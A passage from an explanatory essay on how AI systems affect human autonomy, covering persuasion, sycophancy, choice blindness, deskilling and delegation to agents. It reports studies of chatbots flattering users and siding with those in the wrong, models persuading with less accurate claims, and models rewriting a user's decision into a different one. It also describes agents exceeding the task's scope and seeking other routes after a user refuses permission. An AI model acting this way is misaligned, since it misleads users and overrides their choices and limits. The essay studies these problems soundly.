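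Alternatively, the participants may have considered the arguments, found them good and kept their new opinions on purpose. In that case the opinions would be theirs by Christman's standard, even though they came from a biased source. Giving participants a general warning can't show which explanation is correct. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shift would have faded in a month.

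### Agreement that passes for an outside opinion

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement with the user, or flattery, sycophancy. An attentive user could spot a writing assistant's bias toward one position, but sycophancy is harder to notice because the chatbot's answers change to suit each user, who sees only their own version.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. In an example from Fortune (2026), someone had left litter in a park that had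 no bins. A person on Reddit replied that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home, while ChatGPT blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such agreement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards, users of the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones.

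The one-point difference is between two chatbots that pushed people in opposite directions, one by agreeing with them and the other by criticizing them. The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much each chatbot contributed to the difference. The agreeable chatbot was the more realistic of the two, since it endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

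Users often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that users of the critical chatbot used such words about equally often. An assessor therefore learns almost nothing from a user calling a chatbot objective. The description may even be a warning sign, because in one of the experiments agreement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

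People can also recognise flattery without noticing how it affects them. Fortune quoted Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, as saying that users were unaware that flattery was making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not from a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. An assessor should therefore ask about the bias and its effect separately, with questions such as "Did the chatbot tend to take your side?" and "Would you see the quarrel differently if it hadn't?" Only the answer to the second question bears on whether the belief is the user's own.

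### When influence becomes manipulation

In political debate, people expect the other side to try to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of influence with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for one side in conversations where people could see the arguments and reply. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Models tended to persuade more when they made more factual claims, but the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

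So open influence can be powerful, and the size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether anyone was manipulated. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The victim acts on someone else's plan and believes it is her own. This definition closely fits apparent autonomy, and it explains why the autocomplete experiments seem more sinister than the political conversations, even though both changed political opinions.

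Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation need not be hidden. A man whose mother says "Don't worry about me, I'll just sit here in the dark" knows what she is doing, and he may visit her anyway. According to Klenk, influence is manipulative when the person exerting it doesn't care whether their method shows the other person reasons. The mother fits this definition because she wants a visit and doesn't care whether guilt or a reason brings it about.

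The two accounts differ over Hackenburg's models. The models influenced people openly, so on the hidden-influence view this was mostly not manipulation, although the false claims were a form of deception. On Klenk's view, instructions to use whatever claims persuade people best could make the influence manipulative even when the claims were true. The accounts also differ over sycophancy. On the hidden-influence view, flattery would count as manipulation only for users who don't notice it. On Klenk's view, the focus is on the company, which may have trained the chatbot to produce replies that users rate highly, whether or not those replies help them understand anything.

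Software doesn't care about anything, so an assessor has to look for indifference in how the chatbot behaves. For example, the assessor could describe Ruth's situation to the assistant twice, once with a good part-time post available at another school and once with none. If it recommends data analysis just as strongly both times, the recommendation doesn't depend on the reasons that should matter to her. Klenk's view has the strong advantage that it can be tested this way, without anyone having to read the user's mind. But indifference is very common. A bored salesman who recites a script is indifferent to his customer's reasons, and few people would call him a manipulator if the customer can see that it's a script. An assessor should record both whether the influence responded to reasons and whether the user could see it.

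The EU's AI Act defines the manipulation it bans partly by its result. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

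The quoted words require a comparison with what would have happened without the technique. A control group provides that comparison for groups, but not for individuals. In the 2023 experiment, 45 in 100 people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, and about 35 of those 45 would have said so anyway. If the assistant pushed nobody the other way, the chance that it changed the answer of a given person among the 45 was about 22% (10 divided by 45). An assessor could therefore be sure that the assistant had changed some people's answers and still think, of each of the 45, that she would probably have given the same answer without it.

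The comparison also isn't enough by itself. A frank friend with a good argument can lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is why the Article applies only if there is also a bad technique and an impaired ability to decide. The comparison can also miss cases that matter to autonomy. Suppose Ruth would have resigned anyway after a year of careful thought, but an assistant hurried her into it by concealing her options. Her decision is the same, but she missed the thinking that would have made it her own.

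### Why asking people is not enough

Asking Ruth what influenced her would be much simpler, but she may not know. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own choices. In their best-known experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

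Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned what this shows. If people examined the stockings from left to right and the last pair happened to feel best, a shopper who said she chose it for its feel may have described her experience correctly, even if she didn't know why it felt best. That is a fair criticism of the claim that people have no insight into their choices, but it doesn't help an assessor much. Ruth can truthfully say she chose data analysis because it offers growth, without knowing that the assistant is the reason growth matters to her.

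Experience can make people better at explaining away an influence. Requarth describes a study in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

Experiments on choice blindness show that people can fail to notice when their choice has been replaced. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In the other cases they usually defended the choice they hadn't made, and some gave reasons that could only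 apply to the wrong face. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Later experiments have found the same effect with other materials, though people catch more swaps when they care about the subject. They noticed between a third and a half of the swaps involving moral and political attitudes. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals, and their opinions were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger if they had also given arguments for the reversed position. Asking Ruth to explain her plan could therefore strengthen her attachment to it, so it is safer for an assessor to measure her opinion first and ask for reasons afterwards.

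A replication by Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) is more encouraging. Before revealing the swapped photograph, an interviewer helped some participants describe in detail how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps. People can evidently remember more about a choice than they volunteer, at least when someone skilled asks them soon afterwards. Ruth's choice took three months, so an interviewer would have to go through the log with her stage by stage.

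In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one, as workers do when companies train models on human preferences. Each person then had to justify four choices that Wu had secretly reversed. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then called the one they had rejected "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors.

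Wu's participants had little reason to care which answer won, and their choices agreed with existing ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with about half by chance. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people would miss a reversal of their career plans. It also includes some people who suspected something but kept quiet, since nine participants who had raised no objection described the swaps correctly in a questionnaire at the end. Silence during a conversation is weak evidence that someone hasn't noticed an influence, and a direct question afterwards will identify some of the people who noticed but said nothing.

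When carrying out a person's decision, AI systems can also replace it with a different one. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 people manage an imaginary investment in a start-up. They first worked with a scripted AI assistant to write a letter recommending the start-up to others. Later they decided to withdraw their money and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent that letter, and 11 of them still said at the end that they meant to cancel.

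Those 11 either missed the change or thought it too small to matter. The other 34 no longer said they wanted to cancel. Some may have read the letter and decided that suspension was wiser, while others may have changed their intentions to match what they had sent, like people who defend a face they didn't choose. Commercial models can also make such swaps themselves. Yang had six of them advise a simulated founder who finally decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the email said the company was only pausing or delaying its plan to sell shares to the public.

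### A procedure with two control groups

People often can't say what influenced them, so an assessor has to compare their account with how their beliefs changed. The company behind Ruth's assistant could do this with users who are thinking about a new career.

1. Some weeks before anyone uses the assistant for this purpose, ask people which career they prefer, how sure they are, what matters to them in a job and which options they know of. Mix in unrelated questions.
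2. Assign people at random to use the assistant or to join a control group that thinks the matter over without it.
3. Ask the same questions again, and have everyone make a choice.
4. Ask what influenced them, first in their own words and then by naming the assistant.
5. Take the people who used the assistant and tell a random half of them how it influenced its users.
6. Offer all of them the choice again, including the half who have heard nothing. This second half is the second control group.

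The gap in the first step matters because people who have just stated an opinion may cling to it. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Asking immediately beforehand measures the change precisely, but it also lets people see exactly when they are giving in. A gap of a few weeks is closer to ordinary use, but it gives people time to change their minds for other reasons, which is why the first control group is necessary.

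The fourth step shows whether people noticed. Suppose users of the assistant move 20 points towards data analysis on a 100-point scale and the control group moves 5, so the assistant is responsible for about 15 points. If the users who say it had no effect also moved about 20 points, as a group they were wrong. If they moved only 5, they were probably right, and the extra shift came from people who admitted being influenced. The 2023 experiment on social media couldn't make this comparison because it didn't record participants' views beforehand.

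An assessor who also wants to know how the assistant changed people's beliefs can add a group that uses a different version.

| Suspected route | What to give the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Selecting information | An assistant that also describes the options the ordinary one leaves out |
| Framing | The same facts, with tiredness presented as a reason to rest and not as a sign of growth |
| Supplying words | The same arguments as a plain list, after which people write unaided |
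| Agreeing with the user | An assistant that always gives the best case against the user's plan as well |
| Adapting preferences to the options | A second choice some weeks later, with the missing options restored |

Disclosure should be more specific than the warnings that failed in the autocomplete experiments. Ruth would need to see her answers from before and after, the options the assistant left out, and the point in the log where it first mentioned data analysis. No published experiment on biased autocomplete appears to have tested disclosure this detailed, so it might fail too. Requarth describes a 1997 study by Fogg and Nass in which people praised by a computer felt better about themselves and rated their performance more highly than people who got neutral feedback, even though they knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance. *Knowledge Isn't Power* makes a similar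 point about attachment, noting that people grow fond of film characters they know don't exist.

#### Why some people must choose again without disclosure

Suppose 2,000 users have chosen data analysis after talking to the assistant. The company tells 1,000 of them how it steered them and lets them choose again, and 300 change their minds. This result would not by itself show that 30% of these users had only seemed to decide.

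But people change their minds for many reasons. Some were nearly undecided and would answer differently on another day. Some have slept on it or talked to a husband, and others take the second offer as a hint that they chose wrong the first time. If 220 of the 1,000 users who heard nothing also switch, then disclosure accounts for only 80 of the 300 reversals, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Without the second control group, the company would have blamed the steering for all 300.

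The error can also go the other way. If people who aren't told what the assistant did almost never switch, because they want to seem consistent, then even a few reversals after disclosure suggest that the disclosure had an effect. Suppose 4% of people switch after disclosure and 1% switch without it. The 4% looks like a good result for the assistant, but three-quarters of those reversals happened because people learned what it had done.

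Disclosure might unsettle people whatever it reveals. An assessor can check this by giving users of a balanced assistant an equally detailed and accurate account of their own conversations. If 8 in 100 of them also switch because of it, the first result is better explained by how people react to seeing their own chat logs than by steering. If hardly any do, steering is the better explanation.

People who keep their choice after disclosure are harder to interpret because the assistant may also have shaped the values they used to judge what they learned (the regress problem). If users who know everything still lean 15 points further towards data analysis than the first control group, who never used the assistant, its influence has survived, and the assessor should report that gap alongside the number who changed their minds. A second interview a few months later, after a period without the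 assistant, would show whether the influence lasts.

The users who were told nothing should get the same disclosure as soon as they make their second choice, and another chance to change their minds before they resign. At the end of their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues similarly told every participant that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion and that it was not a real judgment of the participant's behaviour.

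## Testing whether a person can still decide without the AI

Ruth could learn exactly how the assistant steered her and still be unable to choose a career without it. After three months of letting it compare jobs for her, she may no longer trust her own comparisons. An assessor therefore has to test whether she can decide with the assistant switched off.

Competence matters even when today's decision is a good one. Suppose Daniel's benefits system makes the right recommendation in nearly every case this year, and he approves whatever it recommends. Next year the vendor updates the software, and it starts recommending refusal for people whose conditions vary from day to day. If Daniel can still assess a claim, he may notice the odd refusals and go back to deciding such claims himself. If he can't, he will keep approving what the system recommends. His manager could switch the system off, but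 Daniel would still be unable to assess the claims himself.

### Three kinds of competence

Daniel needs to be able to read Marta's file, apply the rules and reach a decision unaided. He also needs to be able to evaluate the AI's output and to know what he values.

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that no row, column or box in a finished grid repeats a number. In many jobs, though, checking takes much of the same knowledge as doing. Daniel won't notice that a physiotherapist's letter is missing unless he knows what a complete file looks like, and he learned that by working through complete files. People can also do a task well and evaluate an AI badly, because AI systems make mistakes that people rarely make. A teacher who writes excellent lesson plans might not think to check whether a chatbot has recommended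 a real book.

Knowing what one values matters most in decisions like Ruth's. She has to work out how much salary she would give up for free evenings, and nobody can look up the answer for her. Daniel needs some of this competence too, because when the evidence is unclear, he has to weigh refusing someone who qualifies against paying someone who doesn't.

### Autonomy within one area of life

A person can lose autonomy at work and keep it elsewhere. Buijsman and colleagues use the term "domain-specific autonomy" for the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular field. They divide it into skilled competence and authentic value formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the field, so it includes both doing the task and evaluating the AI. Authentic value formation is the capacity to develop values and preferences about the field that are really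 one's own.

AI advice can weaken skilled competence in two stages. At first, the user sees neither the reasons for a recommendation nor any sign that it is wrong, so she can't tell which cases need her attention. Later, she works through fewer cases herself, so she loses knowledge and confidence and becomes less willing to override the system. Buijsman and colleagues cite research that found that, among auditors with similar amounts of experience, those who had mainly worked with audit-support software were worse at audit tasks.

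Buijsman and colleagues hold that a person's values are authentic only if she can become aware when they change, since otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. The evidence that AI causes such hidden changes is weaker. In one experiment they describe, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. This shows that a habit of judgment can persist without the AI, but it doesn't show a change in what people care about. Buijsman and colleagues present the gradual change in values as a hypothesis.

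Their proposals begin with the roles of people and AI systems, and they prefer giving people a task of their own to having them correct the AI's work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, for example, one radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than having the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill.

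They also propose giving users "defeaters", information that counts against relying on a particular output. NarxCare uses patients' medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, to predict whether they are addicted to opioids. A note that a vet had prescribed the drugs would give the doctor a reason to disregard a high score. Daniel's system could similarly warn him when a claim is unlike those it learned from. To support reflection on values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", such as a pause that makes users consider what they want before they continue.

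Independent roles seem the most promising of these proposals because they keep people in practice. They also require the most labor, since someone has to do the work that the office hoped to save. Warnings require less, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that warnings still need testing. A caseworker who learns to wait for warnings may also stop checking cases without them.

### Experiments on learning and practising with AI

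People who rely on AI often do worse without it than people who don't, but they may have been weaker to begin with. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items a minute right on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the slower ones may have asked more often.

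Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of 52 programmers would have an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar code library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which the paper describes as a 17% difference, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

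The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise an AI that writes it. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those who had it) and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison can't establish that asking about concepts protects learning.

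Unlike Shen and Tamkin, who studied a new skill, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) mostly tested one that people already had in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the best controlled of their three randomised experiments, 585 people passed an easy test on fractions and then did 11 more problems, either alone or with a chatbot that would give them the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The chatbot group solved 71% of these problems, and the group that had worked alone throughout solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its screening had removed more of the weak participants from the group without AI.

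Among people who had the chatbot, those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they didn't use it solved 89%. The group that never had a chatbot solved 77%. Having a chatbot without using it wouldn't teach anyone fractions, so the non-users were probably more determined or better at the harder problems. Differences between the people who chose each method may also explain some of the gap between hints and answers.

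Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. The participants had missed some practice, and some may not have felt like trying once they lost the chatbot, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. In the earlier experiment, people who lost the chatbot skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. An unaided test therefore measures willingness to try as well as ability. Both matter because a person who could work out a decision but gives up after a minute will still take the AI's advice.

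The type of help matters too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their results in maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores in a later unaided exam by 17%. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm. The paper also mentions an experiment that found no later loss of skill.

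### Observational evidence from students and doctors

Rismanchian and colleagues' own study covers far more people over a much longer period, but without random assignment. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but they have to manipulate a plot on the screen to answer its graph problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems.

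In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, that would mean a drop to about 53%. The data are consistent with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers couldn't see who had used AI. But in unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the students themselves would be unlikely to make people worse at word problems only in supervised tests.

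The best-known evidence that experts lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the colon with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% for colonoscopies they did without the AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

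However, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Randomised trials usually find that such systems raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Or the doctors may have been searching less carefully, whether the AI was on or off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI.

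A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change in the inexperienced doctors' rate between the first period and the last.

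Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI has gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a tool that didn't help them. The trial doesn't rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden some decline.

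The evidence that AI can keep people from learning or practising a skill is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes experts to lose skills they already have.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

People who lack a skill can still protect themselves by recognising that they don't know the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, using film questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

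Penalties for wrong answers helped only a little. In an experiment that reminded people of the penalty before every question, people without AI declined to answer 41% of the time, and people with AI 8%. The AI's answer affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically and mistakes carried no penalty, they declined only 1% of the time, against 35% without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9, although people with AI got fewer answers right.

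The experiments show that people's doubts are a poor safeguard while the AI is giving them answers. They don't show that anyone had lost the ability to recognise their own ignorance. Someone who trusts a chatbot may reasonably think she knows the answer once it has told her, and the experiments didn't take the AI away to see whether people would start saying "I don't know" again. Some of Daniel's test files should therefore lack an essential medical report, so that the right response is to ask for more evidence.

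### When losing a skill is harmless

A sailor who has satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still chooses where to go, and she can now find her position under cloud. If the GPS shows her in the wrong place, she can check it against a chart, the depth of the water, the coastline or a second receiver. If every such loss of skill were harmful, written records would be harmful too, since they spare people from memorising things.

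AI can also give people competence they never had. Marta may not know that the benefit rules allow a one-year award, and a chatbot could tell her so and help her ask for one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who had trained without it. The evidence is weak because the study included only six doctors and did not assign them randomly, but it suggests that AI can sometimes improve people's own skills instead of weakening them.

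Buijsman and colleagues accept that calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic and that this is rarely a problem. They think AI is different because calculators are more reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. AI systems will become more reliable, which weakens the point about reliability. But people find it hard to stay attentive when failures are rare, so a more reliable system may leave its users less able to catch the errors that remain. Whether that matters depends on how much harm those errors do.

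The comparison with GPS is reassuring only if the sailor can still read a chart. Otherwise she couldn't tell a wrong position from a right one, and would go wherever the device sent her. So it is usually more important to keep the ability to evaluate the AI's output than the ability to do the task. Doing the task still matters if people learn to evaluate by doing it, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have, or if nobody else could take over when the AI failed. Daniel's office can manage with some caseworkers who are slow at assessing claims by hand, as long as enough others can do it well.

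Knowing what one values has no equivalent of a second receiver. If Ruth can't say what she wants from work without asking the assistant, a more accurate assistant won't help, because it could only be accurate about preferences it had suggested. People have always worked out what they want by talking to others, and Ruth can too, but she should be able to do it with a friend or a notebook as well as with this assistant.

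### How to run an unaided test

The skills to test are the ones people need to judge the advice, replace it or say what they want. Before installing the system, Daniel's office could get a baseline by having every caseworker decide 30 closed files alone. It could then give the system to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers first and use the others as a comparison group for a year. Every three months, both groups would decide another 30 files without the system. At the end of the year, the caseworkers with the system would work without it for four weeks and take one more test.

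The table gives invented results for the share of files decided correctly.

| | Baseline | After a year | After four more weeks, all unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the system | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Caseworkers without it | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Caseworkers who used the system got 12 points worse over the year. The comparison group also got 2 points worse, perhaps because the later files were harder, so the system was responsible for about 10 points of the decline. After four weeks of unaided work, the gap between the groups was only 2 points, so most of the lost skill had returned.

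The office would have to supervise these tests. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers who studied the maths students would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had looked only at unsupervised tests.

The unaided files should also be in the same format as ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

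Having caseworkers decide files without the system tests whether they can do the task, but not whether they can evaluate the system's recommendations. To test that, the office needs to switch the system back on, plant errors in its recommendations, and count both the errors caseworkers catch and the correct recommendations they reject. Suppose Daniel sees 40 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 24 of the 30 correct ones. He catches most of the errors, but he rejects 80% of both kinds, so he can't tell them apart.

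Ruth's values need a different test because her answers can't be marked right or wrong. Without the assistant, she could rank ten jobs she has never discussed with it and explain the trade-offs she would make. A few weeks later, she would rank ten similar jobs under the same conditions. If her reasons change completely, she may not know what she wants. Many people who have never used a chatbot don't know either, so her test needs a comparison group as much as Daniel's does.

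Letting people describe the experience in their own words also helps. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software students during a semester-long team project. Some got stuck in code they had produced with AI and couldn't understand, which made them rely on the AI even more. This emerged only from open answers and group discussions, not from the survey's fixed-choice questions.

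Some of those students said they had regained their judgment after the course relaxed its deadlines and taught them how to work with AI. For example, they had it work in small steps that they could test, or asked it to explain its code. These are the students' own accounts, not measurements of skill, but they suggest that recovery may take teaching as well as time away from the AI. Beginners are especially likely to need the teaching. A new caseworker who has only used the system has no earlier skill to recover, so the office should compare her with recruits who learned the job without it.

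*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that defence and aerospace organisations regularly have operators work without AI and track their unaided performance alongside the condition of the equipment. How often they should do this depends on how quickly someone might have to take over. If Daniel's system fails, the office can delay some claims while he gets back into practice, but a doctor whose AI stops working halfway through a colonoscopy needs the skill immediately.

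## Judging decisions that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf

People often hand a task to an AI agent because they don't care about keeping the skill. Suppose Nina's washing machine breaks. She gives an agent her card details and asks it to buy a good replacement for under $600 and sell her old bicycle. She could compare forty machines and haggle over the bicycle herself, but she would rather spend the evening with her children.

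If Nina knows that the agent is choosing, she has delegated the choice, and it hardly matters whether she could have made it alone. An assessor needs to know what she delegated and whether the agent stayed within that.

### Why letting an agent decide can be autonomous

Gerald Dworkin argued in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that someone who chooses the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. Choosing who decides is itself a decision. One of his examples is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that the Sirens can't lure him onto the rocks, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When the sailors refuse to untie him, they are carrying out his earlier decision, even though he now wants to be released.

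Yang found a modern equivalent among public posts about AI assistants. A programmer who wanted to learn how a project fitted together told the assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

Joseph Raz explained when it makes sense to defer, mainly to governments and other authorities. Under his normal justification thesis, from *The Morality of Freedom*, an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Nina wants clean clothes, low bills and a machine that lasts. If the agent's choice is likely to serve those aims better than her own would, she acts on her own reasons by letting it choose.

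On this view, an agent has to earn deference one subject at a time. It may be excellent at comparing washing machines but hopeless at judging what a used bicycle is worth. It also has to serve Nina's own reasons. If she works nights and needs a quiet washing machine, the agent that is best for most people may be wrong for her.

Raz thinks people can defer and still reject clear mistakes, which are not always the large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers and only one has a decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong, but a total that is off by thousands may look normal. Similarly, Nina can reject a machine that is too wide for her kitchen without repeating the agent's research, but she won't notice that the agent overlooked a better one.

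Some choices matter partly because people make them themselves. In later work Raz added that deference is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* tests this by imagining studies that show people are significantly more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts have chosen. Many people would still want to choose their own spouse. They needn't be confused about the evidence, because part of what they want is a marriage that they chose.

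Some people sincerely prefer an arranged marriage to choosing their own spouse, and Dworkin's argument gives no reason to call them less autonomous. An assessor should therefore ask how much the person cares about making a particular decision themselves, rather than keep a list of decisions that nobody may delegate.

### Where the argument stops

These arguments assume that people know what they are handing over, but users of AI agents often don't. In an example from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled that out if they had thought of it.

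Even precise permissions can leave the scope of a task unclear. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked without exceeding the permissions they had been given. If Nina's agent finds a machine for $500 and adds a $90 warranty, it has stayed within her $600 limit but bought something she didn't ask for. Agents are also designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission for something.

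Delegation can also expand in small steps. Nina might let the agent choose her washing powder, then her groceries, then her electricity supplier, until it runs much of her household budget.

She may not even have agreed to each step, because many services ask for consent once and then treat it as covering everything. Someone who clicked "accept" two years ago has not set the limits that Odysseus did. He named the act he was giving up and the danger he feared, and the arrangement ended when the ship had passed the Sirens.

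Finally, a person may have the right to take a decision back but no practical way to do it. If the agent buys Nina something non-refundable, she can't return it. If the agent has handled her energy contracts for years, she can stop using it at any time, but she may not know which company supplies her or when the contract ends.

### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) turns concerns like these into five conditions that must all hold for delegation to be legitimate, meaning compatible with the person's agency. The table applies them to Nina.

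| Condition | What the assessor asks | What Nina would need | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did she choose what to delegate, and can she withdraw it? | Separate permissions to buy, to sell and to share facts about her | The agent sells the bicycle because she once accepted an app's general terms |
| Bounded scope | Are there clear limits on what the agent may do? | A price limit for the machine alone, and a lowest price for the bicycle | The agent adds a warranty because the total is still under $600 |
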